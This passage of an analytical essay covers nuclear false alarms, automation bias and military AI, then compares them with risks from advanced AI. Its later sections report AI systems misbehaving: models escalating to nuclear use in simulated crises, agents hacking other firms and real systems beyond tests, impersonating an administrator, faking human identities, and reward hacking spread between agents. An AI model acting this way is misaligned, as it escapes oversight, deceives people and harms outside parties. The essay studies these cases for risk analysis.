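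The American system could detect launches anywhere in the world, and its operators had good reason to trust it. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, thought the overall chance of a false alarm leading to a launch might be higher in the United States than in Russia, even though serious false alarms might be much rarer in the American system, because American operators would be less likely to question one. He concluded that lowering the readiness of American missiles would reduce the danger even if Russia did nothing in return.

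As evidence, Podvig pointed out that satellite data had helped expose the false attack of November 1979, whereas in similar Soviet incidents doubts about the data came mainly from the operators. The American record is mixed. In October 1979 NORAD repeatedly reported high confidence in a "missile" that was an old rocket body. But in June 1980 American officers, though they trusted the system as a whole, quickly noticed that the numbers on their displays made no sense and doubted the report.

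Podvig worried mainly that repairs would raise confidence in the equipment faster than they improved its performance. He thought a single large repair was especially dangerous because operators would have no time to learn from experience how far to trust the new equipment. New parts could also cause confusion. Some experts had proposed putting sensors next to missile silos so that each country could see that the other had not launched. If one of these sensors reported nothing during a crisis, officers might suspect that somebody had tampered with it.

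Sharing data could go wrong in a similar way. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but by 2006 they had not carried out the agreement. If one country's warning systems showed an attack and the other's data did not, the exchange was supposed to reassure the first country. But in a serious crisis, each side would have reason to distrust the other's data.

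### When fewer false alarms mean more launches

Podvig did not put his argument in symbols, but it fits a short formula:

rate of mistaken launches = *f* × *q*

Here *f* is the false-alarm rate and *q* is the chance that leaders launch when they receive a false alarm. Repairing the warning system lowers *f* but may raise *q*. If repairs make false alarms a hundred times rarer, mistaken launches become more common only if leaders become more than a hundred times as likely to launch in response to each false alarm.

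Such a large change is possible if leaders have a fixed threshold. In the earlier crisis example, where the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each hour, an alarm had a 49 percent chance of being real. If a repair cuts the false-alarm rate to 1 in a million, the figure rises to 99 percent:

(0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.000001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.99

Leaders who launch only when they are at least 90 percent sure of an attack would never launch on an alarm from the old system alone, but they would launch on every alarm from the repaired one, including the false ones. Leaders with a threshold of 40 percent would launch on every alarm from either system. The table gives the chance of a mistaken launch during a 30-day crisis.

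| Leaders' threshold for launching | Old system | Repaired system |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent sure | 0 | 0.07% |
| 40 percent sure | 7% | 0.07% |

The same repair creates a small risk if leaders are cautious, but removes nearly all of a large risk if they are hasty. If their response changes more gradually, the result depends on how much it changes. With false alarms a hundred times rarer, mistaken launches would become half as common if the chance of launching on a false alarm rose from 1 to 50 percent, but 60 percent more common if it rose from 0.5 to 80 percent.

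For the cautious leaders, a partial repair would be worse than a thorough one. They first become 90 percent confident that an alarm is real, and so launch on it, when the false-alarm rate falls to about one per 95,000 hours. At that rate, the chance of a mistaken launch in a 30-day crisis is about 0.8 percent, roughly ten times the figure for the fully repaired system. Any further improvement lowers the risk, because the leaders already launch on every alarm and there are fewer false ones.

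Misplaced confidence in the repair would be worse still. If officers believed it had cut false alarms to 1 in a million per hour but the real rate was still 1 in 10,000, they would be 99 percent sure of an attack when the evidence justified only 49 percent. The cautious leaders would then face the same 7 percent risk as the hasty ones.

All these figures assume a crisis. In a calm period, with a 1 in 100 million chance of attack each hour, an alarm from the repaired system would mean less than a 1 percent chance that an attack was under way. Leaders who reasoned correctly would not launch on it. Podvig also thought Russia could not rely on launch on warning in peacetime, but in 2006 he wrote that Russia seemed to have that option in a crisis. He has since argued that Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. If Russian leaders would do the same, *q*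 is close to zero no matter how good the sensors are, and repairing them would do little harm.

### How far people trust a reliable machine

Nobody can measure how readily leaders would launch on a false alarm, but psychologists have studied a related tendency, called automation bias, to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

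A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera supports part of Podvig's argument. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes the review as finding that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Apparently people check a machine less when they have had no recent reason to. But the review compared steady with varying accuracy, so it does not show whether the extra errors would outweigh the benefit of a machine that is wrong less often.

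Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show the danger of trusting an automated system. American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that identifies friendly aircraft. They add that established practice favoured the automated settings. The accidents fit Podvig's worry about undeserved confidence in the equipment. They are weaker evidence about highly reliable systems, because the Patriot's identification was not reliable enough to justify the trust placed in it.

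Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they played ten more, with only seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then suggested an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

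The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers sometimes described it as having undergone "extensive testing and training" and sometimes as still being tested. They chose at random whether its advice was right, so the description did not predict the advice's accuracy.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. Describing an AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. Participants' knowledge and experience of AI made more difference. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 percent for those with the least, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

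In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets showed less automation bias. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the comparison group.

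Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement. But the cadets also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the comparison group, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to take advice about it. Missile-warning officers, however, cannot look at a missile and check.

The effects in these experiments are far smaller than the hundredfold change in the worked example. If a repair made false alarms a hundred times rarer and leaders only twice as likely to launch on each one, mistaken launches would become fifty times rarer. But a quick judgement about a picture is a poor model of a launch decision, and military procedures can turn a small change in confidence into a large change in response. Under the NORAD rule that Blair described, a high-confidence assessment would bring in the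 president, while a slightly weaker one might not. A small improvement in the sensors could therefore change whether an alarm reaches the president, even if it hardly changed what any officer believed.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example. The ship's Aegis system recorded the Iranian aircraft's climb and its civilian transponder code, but the crew had to decide what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The case still shows that disregarding accurate data can be as deadly as accepting false data.

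### What better sensors can rule out

Reliable sensors can also show that an alarm is false. In November 1979, the satellites and radars detected nothing, which would have reassured officers much less if they had thought the sensors were full of gaps.

The value of a negative report depends on what share of attacks the sensor would detect. If a working sensor that detects 95 percent of attacks reports nothing, the odds of an attack fall to about a twentieth of their previous value. In the worked example, a negative report from an independent sensor of this kind would lower the chance that the old system's alarm was real from 49 to about 5 percent. If the second sensor detected only half of all attacks, the chance would still be 32 percent. Even for the repaired system's alarm, a negative report from the 95 percent sensor would lower the chance from 99 to 83 percent, and leaders with a 90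 percent threshold would not fire.

Podvig's earlier article on the Soviet warning satellites supports part of this reply. Podvig (1994) called signals from two kinds of sensor essential for avoiding false alarms, but added that the Soviet Union could not strictly follow this principle because it never completed its radar network. Completing the network could therefore reduce the danger, provided that officers waited for signals from both kinds of sensor and the two did not share a computer or communications link that could corrupt both signals at once.

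Waiting is harder for Russia than for the United States, because Russian radars are closer to the targets of an attack and American submarines can fire from nearby. In most of the attacks Podvig modelled in 2006, American officers would have had both satellite and radar confirmation 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russian officers might have detected nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have had confirmation until 15 to 17 minutes before it, or even 10. Better Russian sensors would help most if they gave officers time to compare reports, not just a more convincing first alarm.

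Another objection to leaving a warning system in disrepair is that it may miss a real attack. Leaders who know this may decide in a crisis to strike first, or to launch on weak evidence, because they cannot be sure they are not already under attack. A working system could reassure them. It might also show who had launched an attack, which could prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

Podvig considered these benefits marginal. He argued that a lack of warning is no problem if the command system does not depend on warning, and that countries might enter crises more readily if they believed good sensors would keep those crises under control. He gave no example of the second effect. His first argument is stronger, but it holds only if leaders have really given up launching on warning. Podvig assumed that Russia had kept the technical ability to do so, and his preferred remedy was to remove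 warning systems from the launch decision. If governments will not do that, they must choose between a poor warning system and a better one, and the case for keeping the poor one is much weaker.

### Russia's warning system in 2026

Russia has since done much of the repair itself. *Early warning*, a page on Podvig's research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists eleven modern Voronezh radars at eight sites, all on Russian territory, along with several older radars. Russia built this network over about two decades, so its officers have had more time to learn its faults than a single foreign-funded repair would have given them. Outsiders do not know how often alarms occur or how officers treat them, so they cannot tell whether those officers have become more willing to believe an alarm.

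The satellites are in worse condition. All of the old Oko satellites had stopped working by 2015, and Russia then had no warning satellites for several years, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025). It has since launched six of a planned ten satellites of a new type, called Tundra. Four were working in January 2024 and apparently three in March 2025. Unlike Oko, the new satellites are believed to be able to look straight down at the earth. This could let them detect missiles launched at sea, but they must then tell rocket exhaust from reflected sunlight without the shallow viewing angle that helped Oko.

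On 28 December 2025, Podvig reported on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that perhaps only one Tundra satellite still worked, because the others had stopped making their usual orbit corrections. Four days later he partly withdrew this, explaining that the old satellites had to hold their orbits very precisely but the new ones may not need to (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2026). Satellite tracker Jonathan McDowell had noticed that the high points of four satellites' orbits had hardly moved. Another observer, Scott Tilley, found that all four had been drifting west together since about September, which looked like a planned manoeuvre, and he was still picking up radio signals consistent with normal operation.

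Podvig found these arguments fairly convincing but still thought the missing corrections might be a sign of trouble. He expected the situation to become clearer within months, but Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* lists no later post about the satellites. According to his status page, four satellites may be operational. That many could cover all the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full ten.

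Podvig is not alarmed by the missing satellites, because Russia depends on its satellites much less than the United States depends on its own. But from the start he made an exception for a sudden loss of warning, or one that officers discovered only during an attack. The decline after 1991 was slow, and the Russian military understood it.

On 23 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked the radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and appear to have damaged both of its Voronezh radars. The radar at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days later, but it is unclear whether it was damaged. The status page still lists the Armavir radars as operational, but the August 2026 update on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces says it is not known whether they are working again.

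This was much closer to Podvig's exception than the slow decline of the 1990s was. Russian officers presumably knew at once that they had lost coverage, but they had to judge why someone had attacked a nuclear warning radar. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the attack made little sense as the start of a nuclear strike. If the same radars had failed during a confrontation between Russia and the United States, officers could have taken the loss as warning of an attack.

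## AI in military warning and crisis decisions

Armed forces could use AI at four points between a sensor and a decision. It could sort sensor data, for example by separating rocket exhaust from sunlight on clouds. It could combine sensor reports with intelligence into a single assessment. It could advise commanders by summarising a situation or proposing responses. It could also act without human approval. If AI misreads sensor data, officers can still check its report against other sensors, but a leader advised by AI may know little about the situation beyond what the AI provides.

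### Which uses are documented

Early-warning sensors in the nuclear command system already use simpler forms of AI to sort some of the data, according to *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, by the American science policy group FAS. The system has more than 200 components, and AI decision-support tools may be added as confidence grows.

Official statements about the other uses mostly describe ambitions. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said the first nation to harness AI responsibly for purposes including sensing, analysis, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also wanted to preserve human judgement. Armed forces already use AI to combine intelligence in conventional war, and Palantir's Maven suggested targets in Iran.

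Air Force and Space Force officials expect AI to speed up decisions and help process intelligence, according to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. They insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons and that people will be "in or at least on the loop". Someone in the loop has to approve an action before it happens. Someone on the loop can only step in to stop it, so the action goes ahead if that person hesitates.

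None of these officials describes a system that could launch nuclear weapons without approval. The closest known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that, once switched on, Perimeter looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who still had to act. The American writers Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need its own automated response in case an attack destroyed the command system before anyone could retaliate.

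### How AI could reduce false alarms

AI could help most with errors that a quick comparison would expose. Software that constantly compared the displays with the sensors could have flagged the false attack warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 in seconds. Ordinary software could do much of this too. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the broader argument that AI can process far more data than people can in the same time, so it might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks and give leaders longer to decide.

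Under Barrett and colleagues' assumptions, lengthening the decision period from 12 to 15 minutes would cut the chance of an unresolved alarm in a 30-day crisis from 49 to about 25 percent. But leaders would benefit only if they used the extra time to check the warning. A military that can assess an attack faster may instead come to rely on launching sooner.

An AI warning system would have very little real data to train on, because nobody has ever recorded a real missile attack on a nuclear power. Developers would have to use test launches, simulations and past false alarms. This data would not include the errors that people failed to foresee. Before October 1960, for example, Thule's operators had no recording of the moon rising through their radar beams. An AI system might flag such a signal as unfamiliar, or confidently classify it as the closest match in its training data, which would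 be a missile.

Training data can also reflect a government's fears. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the American advisory board's finding that the Soviet Union fed its RYaN computer program selective data, which tended to confirm what officials already believed about American aggression. The unfinished program probably did little harm in 1983, but the same problem could arise with any system that learns from intelligence reports. Automation bias might then lead officers to accept the system's conclusions.

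### What the promises of human control leave open

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form, all except Israel and North Korea. The US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

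On 1 December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system for nuclear weapons, not only of the launch decision. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), all the nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained.

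The United States voted against the UN resolution on nuclear command. It also opposed a separate resolution on military AI, which it said could lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The military AI resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also against. The resolution on nuclear command also calls for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which gave the nuclear powers another reason not to support it, so these votes do not show that they reject human control.

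A promise that a human will decide still allows AI to shape the information that person sees. If AI wrote the short briefing an American president would receive before deciding, it would help determine which doubts the president heard. A summary that gave only an overall probability of attack could leave out the kind of detail that made Petrov doubt his alarm, such as the small number of missiles.

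Combining evidence could also lead people to count some of it twice. Suppose an AI system reported the 49 percent chance of attack from the earlier worked example, which already takes the crisis into account. An officer who thought this figure came from the sensor alone might adjust it for the crisis again and reach 99.99 percent. To prevent this, the system would have to show what the sensor had detected separately from the adjustment for the crisis.

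### Would automation make a threat more believable?

A government might give up human control to force an opponent to back down, much as a driver in a game of chicken can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated nuclear threat works this way. British participants read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft, so a false alarm could cause a nuclear strike that no one had decided on.

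In the first study, 800 members of the public estimated that Russia was about 12 percentage points more likely to carry out the threat when it was automated. They also thought accidental use was about 13 points more likely. In a second study, with about 1,060 people and less dramatic wording, participants again found the automated threat more credible.

Among 117 members of Parliament, however, automating the threat made almost no difference. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1 percent with automation and 38.5 percent without it, and their estimates of the risk of an accident were also close. They were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The politicians' answers matter more because politicians are closer to the people a threat would have to influence. Their answers suggest that a government would gain little by automating a threat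 it could make anyway. The study did not test how anyone would respond to a missile warning from an automated system.

### Language models in simulated crises

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could write assessments and propose responses. Researchers were studying their choices in simulated crises before the current generation of models. Jensen and colleagues summarise two studies from 2024. In one, Rivera and colleagues had language models govern invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few games ended in nuclear use. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario.

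Payne (2026) simulated longer crises in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention.

Models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The difference matters for missile warning because an incoming missile always imposes a deadline.

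Payne also built accidents into the games. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took it knew the increase was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and an accident raised it to all-out war. In another game, Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks, and that it would take advantage of this. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, but that figure mostly reflects the rates Payne set. Because the accidents were real escalations, the games do not show how a model would interpret a false radar report.

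The game's rules help explain the high rate of nuclear use. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Some scenarios also included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated was partly doing what the game rewarded, although real leaders may also believe that escalation would benefit them.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested AI models with single questions instead of long games. They wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They chose threats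 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

Payne's 95 percent differs partly because it counts games instead of decisions. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the difference must come from factors such as the rules, scenarios, deadlines and exact models used. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

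For anyone considering a model's advice, the more useful result is that the advice often changed between runs. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. Asking a model several times could expose unstable advice, much as conflicting displays exposed the fault of June 1980. But consistent advice is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

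Small changes in the instructions can have large effects on whether a language model chooses to launch a nuclear weapon in a simulation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine language models a board game in which launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory over an opponent who could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. When its side was winning, it launched in 40 percent of English runs, but in 93 percent when it was also told to do all its reasoning in English. Most of the other models launched nearly every time in either language.

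Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This makes the results harder to apply to a real command post, where a model might refuse, or might treat a real crisis like the games it had seen. Simulations can show that a model's advice is unstable or that a deadline makes it more aggressive, but researchers would have to test officers working with the model to learn whether the advice would change a commander's decision. All the models in these studies are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

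### The disputed role of AI at Minab

People used AI to help choose targets in the American strike on the school in Minab, but it is still unclear how much the AI contributed to the error. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's reporting that Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

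Palantir denies that its software was at fault. The school's database entry was already wrong, so planners could have made the same mistake without Maven. Software that compared the entry with recent images might have caught the error.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

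David Petraeus, a retired American general who was not speaking as a participant, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the strike. If he is right, human approval did not prevent it. EconoTimes reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The military began its investigation in March, but the Pentagon delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The findings might show whether Maven displayed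 the age of the school's entry, how long the reviewers had to examine it, and which checks they had stopped making by hand.

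## Where the comparison with advanced AI holds and where it breaks

An AI system can do serious harm without being part of a weapon. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and AI companies now look for signs of misalignment much as warning crews looked for missiles. The evidence is often doubtful, and the companies have to judge it while competing with each other.

Writers disagree about how much nuclear history can teach us about AI. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued that military AI, like nuclear forces, will suffer normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and concluded that promises of meaningful human control offer little protection against them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nuclear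 weapons as a model for most non-military AI. They think nuclear power is a better comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and fear of reactor accidents produced a public backlash that held the industry back.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for military AI, so both arguments can be correct, each about a different kind of system. It is harder to tell which argument applies when a private company builds a general-purpose system that can break into other people's computers.

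### Rivalry and safeguards

In October 1962, crews at Malmstrom skipped safety checks to ready their missiles sooner. Critics of AI companies think commercial rivalry has a similar effect. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin complained that the company's revised safety policy had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also cited an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

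Amodei defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility but conceded that the company could have handled the comment better. He argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry, which he calls a "race to the top", and listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money. We can't tell from either man's list what Anthropic would have done without rivals.

AI companies have sometimes slowed down despite competition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said on 18 August 2026 that it would slow its model development after one of its AI agents hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, such as running programs or using websites.) Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training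 to improve safety. The Strategic Air Command, by contrast, was still using its risky Arctic route two months after a navigation error exposed the danger. But both companies slowed down only after serious incidents, so their restraint is weak evidence about what they would do without one.

### When a failure looks like an attack

In November 1961 the Strategic Air Command lost contact with its warning stations and alerted its bombers, because officers thought an attack was the most likely explanation. A runaway AI agent could cause the same kind of mistake. The Hugging Face break-in surprised OpenAI's own officials, and the victim of such an intrusion cannot easily tell whether a person ordered it.

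Some AI agents have left evidence that makes their actions look like a person's. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They made some edits under an administrator's name, in one case by replacing a Latin letter in the name with an almost identical Cyrillic one. In a separate British test, agents created fake human identities to deceive people.

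If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese military network during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese officers would have good reason to suspect the American government, and an explanation that a test had gone wrong would sound like a cover story. Neither Moody nor X-Risk Daily describes a government mistaking an AI accident for an attack in this way, so the danger is still hypothetical. Officials would also usually have longer to investigate an intrusion than a missile warning. But the Cold War reasoning still applies well, because how observers interpret a fault depends on what they already fear, whatever caused it.

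### Checks that fail together

A second check adds little if the same fault can cause both to fail. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how much AI agents influence each other in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Other agents cheated by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test required, which their instructions forbade and which researchers call reward hacking.

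When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that a program would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

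Suppose a manager gave the same task to three agents and took their agreement as confirmation. If each independently had a 33 percent chance of cheating, all three would cheat about 4 percent of the time (0.33³). If the second and third agents could see the first one's accepted cheat, and each then had a 94 percent chance of cheating, all three would cheat about 29 percent of the time (0.33 × 0.94 × 0.94). The manager might not notice the influence, because the cheating agents in Vaid's first experiment all wrote original code.

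The faulty test was a shared point of failure, like the relay station in Colorado that carried all the supposedly separate warning lines in 1961. But the study is better evidence that errors spread between workers than that reviewers fail together. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, and the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected.

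Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may simply see in the record a method that passes. The label clearly mattered, because copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But many agents still copied, which suggests that having a working method mattered too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Over three further rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent, but it reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. In teams, 61 of 80 other agents cheated after one agent did, but one warning cut this to 12 and a second cut it to two. These cheats were not labelled "accepted" in the record. When the cheat was labelled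 that way, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

The results have limits. All the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the networks. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Using different models for the same job might therefore make their errors less alike, but no model is safe in every setting. Vaid notes that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in another study.

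AI companies already use AI to check AI. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million records of Claude's own activity for cases in which it had broken into outside systems, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is sensible, because no human team could read that much. But if the reviewing model has the same blind spot as the model under review, a clean result is weaker evidence than it appears. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's main assessment of catastrophic risk, also includes a review by Claude. That review is a useful extra reading of the argument, but it is hardly an independent check on Claude.

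### Faults that depend on the crisis

The moonrise that caused the false alarm at Thule in October 1960 would have happened wherever Khrushchev was. Sensors have no aims, so a sensor fault coincides with a crisis only by chance or because people change how they run the system. At the rate Marsh found, a 30-day crisis has about an 8 percent chance of including a serious false alarm. A misaligned AI might act differently because there was a crisis, for example if its operators gave it more authority or had less time to watch it. If a crisis always set off harmful behaviour, the chance of that behaviour during a crisis would be 100 percent, and years of operation without a crisis would not reveal the risk.

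The contrast is only partial, because the alert of October 1962 itself caused many of that month's mishaps, including those at the hastily opened radars. But anyone could see that those radars were unfinished, whereas a flaw that appears only in a crisis may be undetectable in calm periods.

A model can have such a flaw without a hidden plan if its behaviour changes under pressure. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 was much readier to use tactical nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline. Moody objects to calling agents "rogue" because the word attributes human motives to software, but the argument here does not depend on motives. The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 mostly arose in tests, with no crisis to exploit.

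Anthropic divides unknown misalignment into a pervasive kind and a context-dependent kind, which appears only in some circumstances. It expects little harm from the context-dependent kind, but acknowledges that some forms might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Behavior in an international crisis is especially hard to test because developers can only simulate such a crisis.

### Agents can act before anyone decides

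Cold War warning systems gave information to people, who then had to decide what to do. Schelling could therefore argue that decisions, not accidents, cause war. An AI agent, however, can do harm before anyone has made a decision.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then but no longer does. The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were also off. The result therefore shows what the model could do with few barriers, but not how often it would do this in ordinary use.

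Some Cold War weapons, like AI agents, were outside a leader's direct control. The pilots at Volk Field and the captain of the *Vincennes* could fire without asking a president, so their cases resemble those of AI agents more closely than Petrov's does. But people can require approval for an agent's dangerous actions or cut it off from the internet, and they can reverse some of what it does. None of this was possible with a missile in flight. The restrictions have to be in place beforehand, though, because an agent may finish its work before anyone reads the record.

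### No predicted time of impact

The Moorestown radar report of October 1962 collapsed at 9:02 a.m., when no missile hit Florida. Nobody can set such a time for misalignment.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how long even an obvious failure can go unnoticed. The company first examined about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It had missed a set of records, and in August 2026 it found a fourth case among them, dating from January. Anthropic reports that it then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI apparently knew about the wiki takeover for months before the public did.

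Even after an incident is found, its meaning can remain unclear. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a wrongly configured test, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later backed away from this position. A configuration error explains how Claude could reach the internet, but not everything it did once it was there.

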